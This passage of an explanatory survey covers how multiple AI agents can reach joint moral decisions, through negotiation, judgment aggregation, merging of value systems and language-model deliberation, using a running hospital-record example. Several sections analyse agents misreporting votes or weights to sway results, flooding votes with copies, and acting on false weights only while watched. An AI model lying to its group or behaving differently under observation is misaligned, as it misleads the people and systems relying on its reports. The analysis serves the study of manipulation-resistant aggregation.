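The order in which the parties submit their norms can also matter. If the manufacturer's norms and the legal norms come first, the user can read them and design norms to defeat them, which Liao and colleagues consider unfair. Submitting all the norms at once would remove this advantage, but whoever writes the priority rules would still have the most influence.

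### Why accept a loss?

Losing a fair debate does not by itself give an agent a reason to comply. New evidence can change what the agent's own ethics recommends, but if it loses because someone ranked health above privacy, the result shows only that others rank them differently. Jiminy avoids this problem because it is part of the device and can block any action it does not recommend. Agents from different firms in an open market share no such component, so they would have to agree to the result or an institution would have to enforce it.

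Vivek Nallur and Rem Collier take the second approach in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019). They argue that responsibility for a situation will often lie with several agents, so designers cannot settle the right behaviour in advance. Instead, it should emerge from the agents' interaction. Negotiation is one way for agents to reach agreement, and an invented example shows how it differs from debate. The monitoring agent and the physician's assistant each score three arrangements by their own values, with zero for no deal.

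| Arrangement | Assistant's score | Monitoring agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Share every record | 10 | −4 |
| Share only emergency readings, and delete them after a day | 6 | 3 |
| Share nothing | 0 | 0 |

In a debate over whether to share the records, a ranking that puts health first would favour sharing everything, and one that puts privacy first would favour sharing nothing. In a negotiation, both agents can accept the middle arrangement, since each prefers it to no deal. Neither has to accept the other's ranking or anyone's authority to set a common one. Both have a reason to keep the agreement as long as it serves them better than leaving.

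However, the terms of an agreement depend on bargaining power as well as on reasons. If the monitoring agent's owner would lose its contract without a deal, the value of "no deal" might fall to −5, and the agent would accept even the first arrangement. The patient takes no part in the negotiation, whereas an advisor like Jiminy could at least include an avatar for the patient. Negotiation also works only if the agents are willing to trade. If the monitoring agent puts its duty to obtain consent above any payoff, it will refuse even the middle arrangement unless the patient agrees.

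## Voting on moral judgements

Agents that refuse to bargain over a duty can still vote on what the group should do. Voting becomes difficult when they vote on their reasons as well as on the action, because the group's answers must then be consistent with each other. Judgment aggregation is the study of this problem. Each agent answers a list of yes-or-no questions, where some answers constrain others, and an aggregation rule combines the agents' answers into one set for the group. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) presents it to designers of multi-agent systems as a way for agents to decide together what to believe, which goals to pursue and how to divide tasks.

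### Three agents and one record

Suppose a pharmacist requests the diabetic patient's record, and three agents have to decide whether to share it. They agree to share it if the patient has implicitly consented and sharing would prevent serious harm, and otherwise to withhold it.

| Agent | Implied consent? | Prevents serious harm? | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
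| Scheduling agent | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions for sharing the record but votes against sharing it, even though each agent's own answers are consistent. This happens because a different majority accepts each condition, and only the assistant accepts both. If the patient's family later asks why the pharmacist never received the record, the group has no coherent explanation, since by its own findings it should have sent the record.

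The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in 1986, using the example of three judges who had to decide whether a contract existed, whether the defendant had broken it, and whether the defendant was therefore liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can arise even when the questions are not linked by "and". According to List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, majority voting can fail whenever some set of three or more answers is contradictory but would become consistent if any one were dropped. "Yes, yes, no" is such a set here. Majority voting is safe on a single question or on several unrelated ones.

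### Why no rule meets every condition

List and Pettit asked whether some other rule could do better than majority voting. They set four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual answers.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are always complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if agents swap their sets of answers.
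- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the agents' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They proved that no rule meets all four if the list contains two independent questions and a third whose answer is yes exactly when the other two answers are yes.

The three-agent case shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for an answer can matter, and the same number must have the same effect on every question. This also applies to negations, so "withhold" needs as many votes as "share". Two agents vote to withhold and one votes to share, and the group must accept exactly one of these answers, so either two votes are enough and one is not, or one is enough and two are not. In the first case, the group contradicts itself by accepting both conditions, which have two votes each, and refusing to share. In the second,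 which is perverse but not yet excluded, it contradicts itself by rejecting both conditions and sharing.

The argument extends to groups of any size. Suppose that, of five agents, two answer yes to everything, one accepts only consent, one accepts only the prevention of harm, and one rejects everything. Consent and the prevention of harm each get three yes votes and the third proposition gets two, so the same contradiction follows. With an even number of agents, a tie on consent is enough to make the vote fail, because "consent" and "no consent" receive equally many votes and the group would have to accept both or neither.

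### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three agents have to rank patients A, B and C for the only free appointment, and their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three agents put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, covers voting rules more generally. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options accepts all rankings from the agents, always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders each pair of options only by how the agents order that pair. Then the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one agent's ranking always prevails.

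List relates the two theorems by treating a ranking as a set of answers to questions such as "Should A come before B?", where the answers may not be circular. Combining rankings is then a special case of judgment aggregation. Arrow's theorem follows from a later, more general theorem about questions so closely connected that any answer can force any other through a chain of deductions. It does not follow from List and Pettit's theorem, which applies only to rules that treat all agents and all questions alike, because Arrow's theorem does not require this.

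The questions about the patient's record are less tightly connected, since a no to one can never force a yes to another. A rule can therefore satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Under this rule, the group answers yes to a question if every agent does and no otherwise. In the example, the result is "no, no, no", which is consistent. The rule violates systematicity because one agent can block a yes but not a no. An agent that ranks privacy first would probably welcome this, but one that ranks health first would not.

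### Five ways out of the dilemma

Any workable rule has to give up at least one of List and Pettit's conditions. The choice determines what happens to the record.

| Rule | Implied consent | Prevents harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions and deduce the action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote only on the action | No answer | No answer | No |
| Require more than two thirds for any answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
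| Require unanimity for a yes, otherwise answer no | No | No | No |
| Minimise total disagreement | Tied | Tied | Tied |

Voting on the conditions, or premises, gives the group reasons for its action, but it can override what most agents want. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still has the support of two employees, so a vote on the premises would impose the sacrifice.

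Someone also has to decide which questions count as premises. List describes a rule that takes the questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one unless earlier answers already settle it. With the three agents, whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. If the agents vote on consent and then on sharing, they accept consent, refuse to share, and have to conclude that sharing would not prevent serious harm. If they vote on harm and then on sharing, they again refuse to share, but have to conclude that there was no consent. They share the record only if they vote on both conditions first.

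A threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions here because any three majorities of that size share at least one agent, and that agent's own answers are consistent. But only two of the three agents support each majority answer, which is below the threshold, so the group decides nothing and the pharmacist does not get the record.

### Minimising total disagreement

Under a distance-based rule, the group compromises by adopting the consistent set of answers that would require the agents to change the fewest of their own answers in total.

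| Possible result: consent, harm, share | Assistant | Scheduling agent | Monitoring agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three agents' own sets of answers are tied under the rule, so it does not favour the two that would withhold the record.

The tie depends on counting every question equally. If a disagreement about sharing counts double, the totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and both of the best results withhold the record. If disagreements about the two conditions count double instead, the totals are 6, 7, 7 and 9, and the group shares the record. The agents' views are the same in both cases, so a designer who chooses the weights is making a moral decision, even if it looks technical.

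### Protecting a moral minority

A large enough majority can cancel out a minority's views under most of these rules. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two rules meant to prevent this. MaxHam makes the most dissatisfied agent as satisfied as possible, by minimising the largest distance between the result and any agent's answers. MaxEq minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied agents.

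Neither rule breaks the tie over the record. The largest distance is 2 for each of the three tied results, and the gap is 2 for all four possible results. The rules make more difference when a minority faces a large majority. Suppose nine agents answer "yes, yes, yes" and one answers "no, no, no". Minimising total disagreement selects "yes, yes, yes", which is at a distance of 0 from the nine and 3 from the dissenter. Both egalitarian rules select "yes, no, no" or "no, yes, no", which are at a distance of 2 from the nine and 1 from the dissenter.

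The group therefore withholds the record, although nine of its ten members want to share it. The majority's view prevails on one of the conditions, but this has no practical effect. The result would be the same with 99 agents in favour, because adding copies of an existing view changes neither the largest distance nor the gap. This makes the rules resistant to an operator that floods the vote with identical agents, as in a Sybil attack. But the operator can still change the result by adding a single agent with extreme answers.

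MaxEq can also make everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Botan and colleagues give an example with two agents and six questions. One possible result differs from one agent's answers on one question and from the other agent's on three. Another differs from each agent's answers on four questions. MaxHam chooses the first result and MaxEq the second.

### Strategic misreporting

If the three agents vote honestly on each condition, they will share the record. The monitoring agent believes that sharing would avert harm, but it can prevent sharing by voting that it would not. A majority then rejects that condition, and the group withholds the record. The scheduling agent could get the same result by falsely denying that consent was given. Either lie also leaves a false finding on file that could mislead the agents in later cases.

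Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) distinguishes the opportunity to manipulate a vote with such lies, which depends on the rule, from the incentive to do so, which depends on what the agents want. An agent that wants the group to reach the right view on each condition has no incentive to lie about the conditions. If all the agents care only about the action, voting on the conditions leads in equilibrium to the same action as voting on the action directly. The three agents would then withhold the record under either procedure, and the supposed advantage of collective reasons would disappear.

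List reports that agents have no opportunity to manipulate a rule for yes-or-no questions exactly when the rule meets two requirements. The group's answer to each question must depend only on the agents' answers to that question, and more support for an accepted answer must never cause it to be rejected. The unanimity rule that defaults to no meets both requirements, but deciding by the conditions and minimising total disagreement violate the first.

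Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the conflict to questions with numerical answers. They prove that if three or more of the questions constrain one another, no rule can at once treat all agents equally, be neutral between competing views, always give consistent results and prevent manipulation. Taking the median of each answer prevents manipulation but can produce contradictions. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The medians are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Averages can also contradict one another, and an agent can shift an average by exaggerating. This also matters when averaging the weights that agents give to values.

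Agents can also gain by exaggerating under egalitarian rules. Suppose nine agents answer "yes, yes, yes" and the scheduling agent honestly answers "yes, no, no". MaxHam then produces a three-way tie between results, one of which would share the record. If the scheduling agent instead answers "no, no, no", MaxHam eliminates that result. Botan and colleagues prove that every rule with either egalitarian property can be manipulated in some way. However, no agent can gain under MaxHam by abstaining or by reporting the exact opposite of its views, but both tactics can succeed under MaxEq.

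### The cost of computing a result

Deciding by the conditions takes little more than counting votes. A distance-based rule has to find the best of all consistent sets of answers. There are only four sets in the record example, but 30 independent conditions would allow more than a billion. Botan and colleagues show that computing a MaxEq result is about as hard as computing a MaxHam result, and that no known method is fast in every case. Determining whether any result is equally far from all agents is hard even if the questions are independent.

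This does not rule out such methods for small groups of questions. Botan and colleagues express MaxEq in Answer Set Programming, the language of the Robin Hood program, whose solvers often work well on problems of this kind. They leave open whether it is also computationally hard for an agent to find a lie that benefits it, so designers cannot rely on that difficulty to keep agents honest.

### When agents dispute the link

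In every version of the example so far, the three agents accept the same link between the conditions and the action. They might not if they have different ethical principles. Suppose they now agree that there is no implied consent and that sharing would prevent serious harm.

| Agent | Principle | Share? |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's assistant | Share exactly when it prevents serious harm | Yes |
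| Scheduling agent | Share exactly when there is consent and it prevents serious harm | No |
| Monitoring agent | Share exactly when there is consent | No |

Voting on the conditions changes nothing because the agents already agree on them. To deduce an action from the conditions, the group would have to adopt one of the three principles, but the agents disagree about which one. Distance-based rules have the same problem because they need a list of which combinations of answers are consistent. "No, yes, yes" is consistent under the assistant's principle but contradictory under the other two. If the designer makes the scheduling agent's principle a fixed constraint, the assistant cannot submit its honest answers.

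The group could also vote on the link between questions. Slavkovik explains that a designer can treat such a link either as a constraint that everyone must respect or as a question of its own. Dietrich and List likewise add a variable for which constraint is correct. This lets agents express their disagreement but does not resolve it. In the table, for example, each principle has one supporter, so a vote between them would tie.

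Even if one link wins a majority, the result can be worse than in the original dilemma. Suppose the monitoring agent now accepts both conditions but holds that only written consent justifies sharing. The other two agents accept the original link, but each rejects one condition.

| Agent | Implied consent? | Prevents serious harm? | Share exactly when both hold? | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's assistant | Yes | No | Yes | No |
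| Scheduling agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group deduces its action from the first three majorities, it follows an argument that all three agents contributed to but none accepts, and it shares the record against their wishes.

A yes-or-no question about the link may also fail to capture what an agent means. In ordinary propositional logic, "share exactly when both conditions hold" is true whenever the group withholds the record and a condition is missing. An agent that sees no consent and wants to withhold the record would therefore have to accept the link, even if it rejects the principle behind it. Dietrich and List (2007) mention another reading, in which the link also covers hypothetical cases. An agent can then reject the link, both conditions and the action without contradiction. Under this reading,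 their impossibility theorem no longer applies to this kind of question list, but the majorities in the last table would still contradict one another.

Michael Miller's 2008 model addresses the disputed link between reasons and decisions by allowing individuals to reason in different ways. In this model, only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee that the group's decision is consistent with its supporting reasons, and only for a small class of reasoning methods. Agents with different ethical principles are therefore unlikely to find a voting rule that always gives them both a joint decision and joint reasons for it.

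### What agents can still vote on

The agents can vote on the facts, and each can then apply its own principle to the agreed facts. Slavkovik separates questions that have an objectively true answer, such as the weight of an ox, from subjective ones, on which each agent is its own authority. Whether a patient faces "serious harm" is partly factual and partly subjective, but the agents could ask whether the patient is likely to need emergency care within a week without the pharmacist's help. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so the extra votes may add little. On factual questions, the group can also give more weight to agents with a better record, which would be hard to justify on moral ones.

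They can also vote on the action alone. A vote on a single yes-or-no question cannot produce a contradiction, and no agent has to accept another's reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such decisions "incompletely theorized". The drawback appears as decisions accumulate. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and finds in September that these decisions restrict its choice on other spending. Agents that vote on one record at a time may likewise treat two similar patients differently, and an outside agent would have trouble predicting their next decision.

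Finally, agents can adopt a partial link that covers only the cases where their principles agree. The three principles in the first table on the disputed link all recommend sharing a record when both conditions hold and withholding it when neither does. The agents could unanimously adopt a rule for these cases and vote on the action only when exactly one condition holds.

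## Combining different value systems into one

Agents can treat similar patients alike by merging the values behind their votes into a single value system and applying it to every later case. Because a value system contains numbers, the agents can also compromise on numbers between their own, which a yes-or-no vote on a record does not allow.

### The parts of a value system

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) defines a value system as a tuple (*V*, *A*, *X*, Ω). *V* is a set of values and *A* is a set of alternatives. The matrix *X* rates how well each alternative serves each value. Ω gives each value a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, rating each option from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. The table shows the second friend's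 value system, with weighted totals added.

| Value | Weight | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| Tradition | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 3.6 | 4.4 |

One friend thinks he drives badly, so he rates sharing as safer than the private car. Another gives the private car 7 for safety and sharing 1. The friends disagree about how well each option serves a value as well as how much each value matters, so merging their value systems has to produce both a common matrix of ratings and a common set of weights.

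### One formula for many compromises

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the merged value system that is closest to the individual ones. If *t*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s number for item *j*, *s*ⱼ is the merged number and *w*ᵢ is the agent's influence, they minimise

*U*ₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ |*t*ᵢⱼ − *s*ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

They solve this ℓp-regression problem once for the ratings and once for the preferences among values. The parameter *p*, which is at least 1, determines how heavily large disagreements count.

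Suppose the physician's assistant gives privacy a weight of 0.1, the scheduling agent 0.2 and the monitoring agent 0.9, and all three have equal influence.

| *p* | Merged weight | Distance from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

With *p* = 1, the result is the median. Moving it from 0.2 towards the monitoring agent would bring it closer to one agent but take it further from two others by the same amount, so the majority prevails. The result would be the same if the monitoring agent held 0.3 instead of 0.9. With *p* = 2, distances are squared, so a distance of 0.7 counts 49 times as much as one of 0.1, and the result is the mean. As *p* grows, the largest distance increasingly outweighs the rest, and at infinity only the largest counts.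 The result is then halfway between the two extremes, however many agents stand at either end.

The choice of *p* can determine whether the patient's record is shared. Suppose health and privacy are the only values, sharing the record scores 0.75 for health and 0 for privacy, and withholding it scores 0 for health and 1 for privacy. Sharing scores higher overall with *p* = 1 (0.6 to 0.2) and *p* = 2 (0.45 to 0.4), but withholding scores higher with *p* = ∞ (0.5 to 0.375).

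Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. Whoever sets *p* therefore takes a side in a moral dispute, and agents with different ethics may well disagree about which value to use. Lera-Leri and colleagues would like to let each agent choose its own *p*, but some rule would still have to combine the choices.

### Thirty-four countries and one Dutch municipality

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on survey data from the European Values Study for 34 countries, treating each country as one agent. They considered two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and set each country's weight for religiosity to the share of its respondents who thought religion important. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) added results for intermediate values of *p*.

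| *p* | Merged weight of religiosity, equal influence | Merged weight of religiosity, influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, Germany, France and Britain pull the utilitarian result towards permissiveness. Population makes no difference at *p* = ∞, because the weights *w*ᵢ drop out of the formula. The result there, 0.58, is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22. The other 32 countries could take any values between those two without changing the result.

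When several numbers are merged, *p* = ∞ may not give a unique answer, because it determines the result only for the items on which agents differ most. For example, the two papers report 0.234 and 0.159 for how non-religious people judge divorce, on a scale from −1 to 1, and these figures are equally good by the egalitarian standard.

Both extremes can also discard most of the information. In a consultation on energy policy, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six options and explained their choices. Researchers inferred which of five values each resident considered relevant to each option and recorded the results in a matrix, with 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. When Lera-Leri and colleagues merged 795 of these matrices, only the mean preserved the differences in support. With *p* = 1, every entry came out as 0 because no value had majority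 support for any option. The highest support was 45.2%, for the link between leadership and a plan led by the municipality. With *p* = ∞, every entry was 0.5 because each link had at least one supporter and one opponent.

Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend choosing the *p* at which the merged result is equally far from the two extremes. That value was about 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one, so the same *p* can favour the majority in one dataset and outliers in another.

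Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend *p* = 1 for a population with similar views, or for an organiser who wants to limit the influence of a few saboteurs. A high *p* suits a proposal such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matters greatly to a minority and hardly at all to anyone else. An intermediate *p* can correct for groups that participate too little. The formula treats all outliers alike, so following this advice requires someone to judge which are a vulnerable minority and which are saboteurs.

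### Maximin and utilitarian agents

The egalitarian setting follows maximin, a principle of the philosopher John Rawls that gives priority to whoever is worst off. A utilitarian maximises the total instead. If one way of harvesting berries gives three agents 9, 9 and 1 berries, and another gives them 5, 5 and 4, a utilitarian agent chooses the first because the total is 19 rather than 14. A maximin agent chooses the second because the poorest agent gets 4 berries rather than 1.

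Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, builds such principles into each agent's own decisions, so the agents do not have to merge their value systems. In one design, RAWL·E, agents learn norms while applying maximin, which protects the worst-off agent. In simulated berry harvesting, societies of these agents were fairer, had higher social welfare and developed more cooperative norms than societies without maximin. Woodgate does not say whether the comparison included utilitarian agents, so the result does not show that maximin beats utilitarianism. In another design, PriENE, agents combined several principles, and their societies were fairer and more sustainable than those that relied on a single principle.

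Maximin also protects different agents in the two settings. Among the berry harvesters, it protects the one with the fewest berries. In ℓp-regression, it protects the agent whose values are furthest from the compromise, even though that agent may be rich and powerful.

### Groups with a value system each

A compromise of 0.5 between 0.1 and 0.9 represents neither side well. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let agents split into groups, each with a common value system. An agent states two bounds, one for how far the common ratings may differ from its own and one for the weights. Its loss from a proposed set of weights ω is

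Σⱼ ((ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ)/(1 − ωᵢⱼ))²,

where ωᵢⱼ is the agent's own weight for value *j*. The denominator makes an agent less willing to move on values it cares about. The loss from changed ratings works the same way. In the travel example, two friends both give the private car 3 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If their group settles on a rating of 5, the first loses (2/0.4)² = 25 and the other only (2/0.7)², or about 8.

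The agents reach agreement without a central authority:

1. Two agents form a link if their ratings and weights differ by less than the smaller of their bounds.
2. Each agent moves its proposal a little towards its neighbours' proposals and a little back towards its own original value system. This second pull weakens over time.
3. The agents correct their proposals so that the ratings stay on the scale and the weights add up to 1.
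4. Agents cut links to neighbours whose proposals are now too far away and form links with any others that have come within range.

They repeat the last three steps until the proposals settle. Each connected group then shares the value system that minimises its members' total loss.

Suppose the three hospital agents merge only their weights for privacy and health, and each sets a bound of 0.3. The assistant and the scheduling agent form a group with a privacy weight of about 0.12, and the monitoring agent stays alone at 0.9. That group's weight is closer to the assistant's 0.1 than to the scheduling agent's 0.2 because the assistant gives health a weight of 0.9 and so loses more from any change. If all three set very wide bounds, they would form one group with a privacy weight of about 0.47.

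Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation and on the countries of the European Values Study. They gave all agents in a run the same bounds, which they took from the distances between pairs of agents.

| Bound | Dutch groups | European groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
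| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

The researchers compared the agents' losses under the new method with those under two ℓp-regression baselines, one utilitarian (*p* = 1) and one egalitarian (*p* = ∞). The utilitarian baseline left some Dutch participants with very large losses. The egalitarian baseline kept the losses from merged ratings between 8 and 12.33, but most participants did worse than under the new method. Tighter bounds generally reduced losses, and the researchers considered the median bound the best trade-off for the Dutch data. It produced eight groups, one of which ranked becoming a major energy supplier first and another last. In the European data, the median bound separated a mostly Western group from a mostly Eastern one that included Italy and Portugal.

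Some of this improvement is automatic, because agents lose less when they can split up, and an agent in a group of its own loses nothing. The researchers also judged the method by the same losses it minimises, while the baselines minimise something else. A comparison with an ordinary clustering method that produced the same number of groups would have been more informative. Every agent in the experiments could contact every other, so the researchers have yet to test the method on agents that can contact only a few others.

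The algorithm may also violate the bounds, because it compares neighbours' current proposals, whereas the bounds are supposed to limit how far an agreement departs from an agent's original value system. For example, suppose five agents rate an option 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, weight their values identically and accept a change of at most 2.5. Each rating is within 2.5 of the next, so all five agents can gradually converge on 5, which would move the agents at the ends by 4. A final check against the original ratings would detect this.

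Separate value systems suit decisions that can differ between groups, such as energy policy in different districts. The hospital agents have only one record to share or withhold, so their two groups would still have to vote or bargain. Whether such groups would stay together is a question for coalition theory.

### Learning values from choices

All these methods need each agent's value system as input. An agent could report its own, but the report may be false, and a language-model agent may not have an explicit value system to report. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring an agent's value system from its behaviour in two steps.

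The first step is to learn what each value means in practice. Experts compare pairs of action sequences and state how much better one of them serves a given value. If *A* and *B* are the true scores of two sequences, the comparison is recorded as

*y* = e^*A*/(e^*A* + e^*B*),

which is 0.5 for a tie and about 0.73 if the first sequence scores one point more. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these comparisons. The experts have to give degrees because a bare ranking would not show how much of one value an agent gives up for another.

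The other step is to learn the weights from the agent's choices. The program starts with an initial set of weights, calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares this with the real agent's behavior. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

This approach works only if someone has already listed the relevant values and all agents understand them in roughly the same way. The agents must also choose rationally by a weighted sum of values, using other goals only to break ties.

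Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that met these conditions. In one simulation, firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and the program recovered their weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' routes but sometimes inferred the wrong weights. For one driver, whose weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort can look like one who also cares about the environment.

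The inferred weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. They could fail on a network where the fastest road burns the most fuel, and merging them with other agents' weights would count this driver as supporting sustainability, which the driver never did. The researchers also gave the program each simulated agent's complete decision rule, whereas an observer would usually have only a limited sample of trips. Billhardt (2026) extends this work to whole societies of agents, using clustering to allow for groups with different value systems.

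### Weights that cannot be compared

The meaning of a weight depends on the scale of the ratings it multiplies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a traveller who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the traveller takes the motorway. Measuring time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores and change the totals to −9.2 and −9.6, so the traveller would take the city route even though the weights were the same. Two agents that both report "twice as important" may therefore mean different things unless they use the same units.

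Some agents reject such trade-offs. If the monitoring agent puts consent above any gain in health, no weight below 1 on consent can represent this, because a large enough gain in health would outweigh consent. A weight of 1 would leave no weight for health, which the agent still cares about when consent is not at stake. The definition by Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also excludes a weight of 1, which would make their loss formula divide by zero.

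### One value with two meanings

Agents can also agree that a value matters most but mean opposite things by it. Abia and colleagues describe two agents that both put security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. If one rates gun ownership at 1 for security and the other rates it at −1, the average is 0. The merged value system then ranks security first but gives no guidance on guns.

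Merging ratings and weights separately can reverse a unanimous decision. Suppose two agents are considering whether to send a record through a new encrypted channel. Each agent rates the plan from −1 to 1 on each value and approves it if the weighted total is positive.

| Agent | Privacy weight | Privacy rating | Health weight | Health rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.35 |
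| Physician's assistant | 0.1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Merged, *p* = 2 or ∞ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both agents approve of the plan, but the merged value system rejects it. Each agent rates the plan poorly on a value it hardly cares about, and the merger gives that rating much more weight. This resembles the discursive dilemma in voting.

Abia and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents can split an ambiguous value in two, such as public and private security, or leave out any value on which their ratings differ too widely. They can also choose the merged value system whose decisions are closest to their own, which would prevent the reversal in the table. Abia and colleagues call this principle minimal decision divergence. It suits cases with few possible actions, since merging requires comparing the agents' preferences over all of them.

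### Misstated weights

An agent can also gain by exaggerating. With *p* = 2, the three hospital agents arrive at a privacy weight of 0.4 and share the record. If the monitoring agent reports 1 instead of its true 0.9, the mean rises to 0.43 and withholding narrowly wins, by 0.433 to 0.425. With *p* = 1, the same lie changes nothing, because the median stays at 0.2. The egalitarian setting is the easiest to exploit, because the agent with the most extreme report moves the result by half the amount it exaggerates. Botan and colleagues found a similar conflict between equality and honesty in voting.

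As in votes on numerical questions, however, medians taken separately may be inconsistent with each other. If three agents give three values the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), each median is 0.3, so they total 0.9 instead of 1. Here the agents could scale the weights up, but in general, rescaling lets a report on one value affect the weights of the others.

Splitting the agents into groups does not remove the incentive to misreport either. In the group of two, the assistant's preferred privacy weight is 0.1, but the agreed weight is 0.12. If the assistant reported 0.08, the agreed weight would fall to 0.097, almost exactly its preference, because the loss formula gives more influence to an agent that reports a more one-sided view.

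Learning the weights from behaviour makes such lies harder to keep up, because the assistant would have to act on its false weights whenever someone was watching. It could still misstate its reasons without changing its behaviour wherever two values lead to the same action, as speed and fuel economy did on Shanghai's roads.

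## What happens when language models deliberate on moral questions

Voting and merging take the agents' views as given, whereas discussion can change them. If the hospital's agents run on language models, they can argue about the patient's record in ordinary language before anyone counts votes or averages weights. Unlike formal argumentation, this does not require anyone to list the possible arguments beforehand.

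### Factual and contested questions

Researchers can score a group's answers to factual questions for accuracy, but a moral question, such as whether a pharmacist should see a patient's record without consent, may have no agreed answer. If discussion changes the group's verdict on such a question, researchers can't use accuracy to tell whether the agents learned from one another or merely gave in.

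Researchers can assess how a group reached a moral verdict by checking whether each agent committed to a view before seeing the others', whether the verdict stays the same when the agents speak in a different order, and whether the result records any dissent. Most experiments on discussion among language models measure accuracy, so their findings apply only partly to moral questions.

### A shift towards accepting harm

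*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of six language models alone and in groups. An agent working alone read a dilemma, wrote its reasoning and rated the decision described from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. They were told to aim for consensus, and each gave a rating with every message. Afterwards, each wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

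In the main set of dilemmas, someone breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit. The harm is direct in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and indirect in impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result. A higher rating counts as more utilitarian because the rater puts overall welfare above the rule.

Groups rated direct harm as more acceptable than solitary agents did. On personal dilemmas, the estimated shift was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high (e^0.594) for groups as for solitary agents. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other, and ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. The table shows the shift for each model.

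| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
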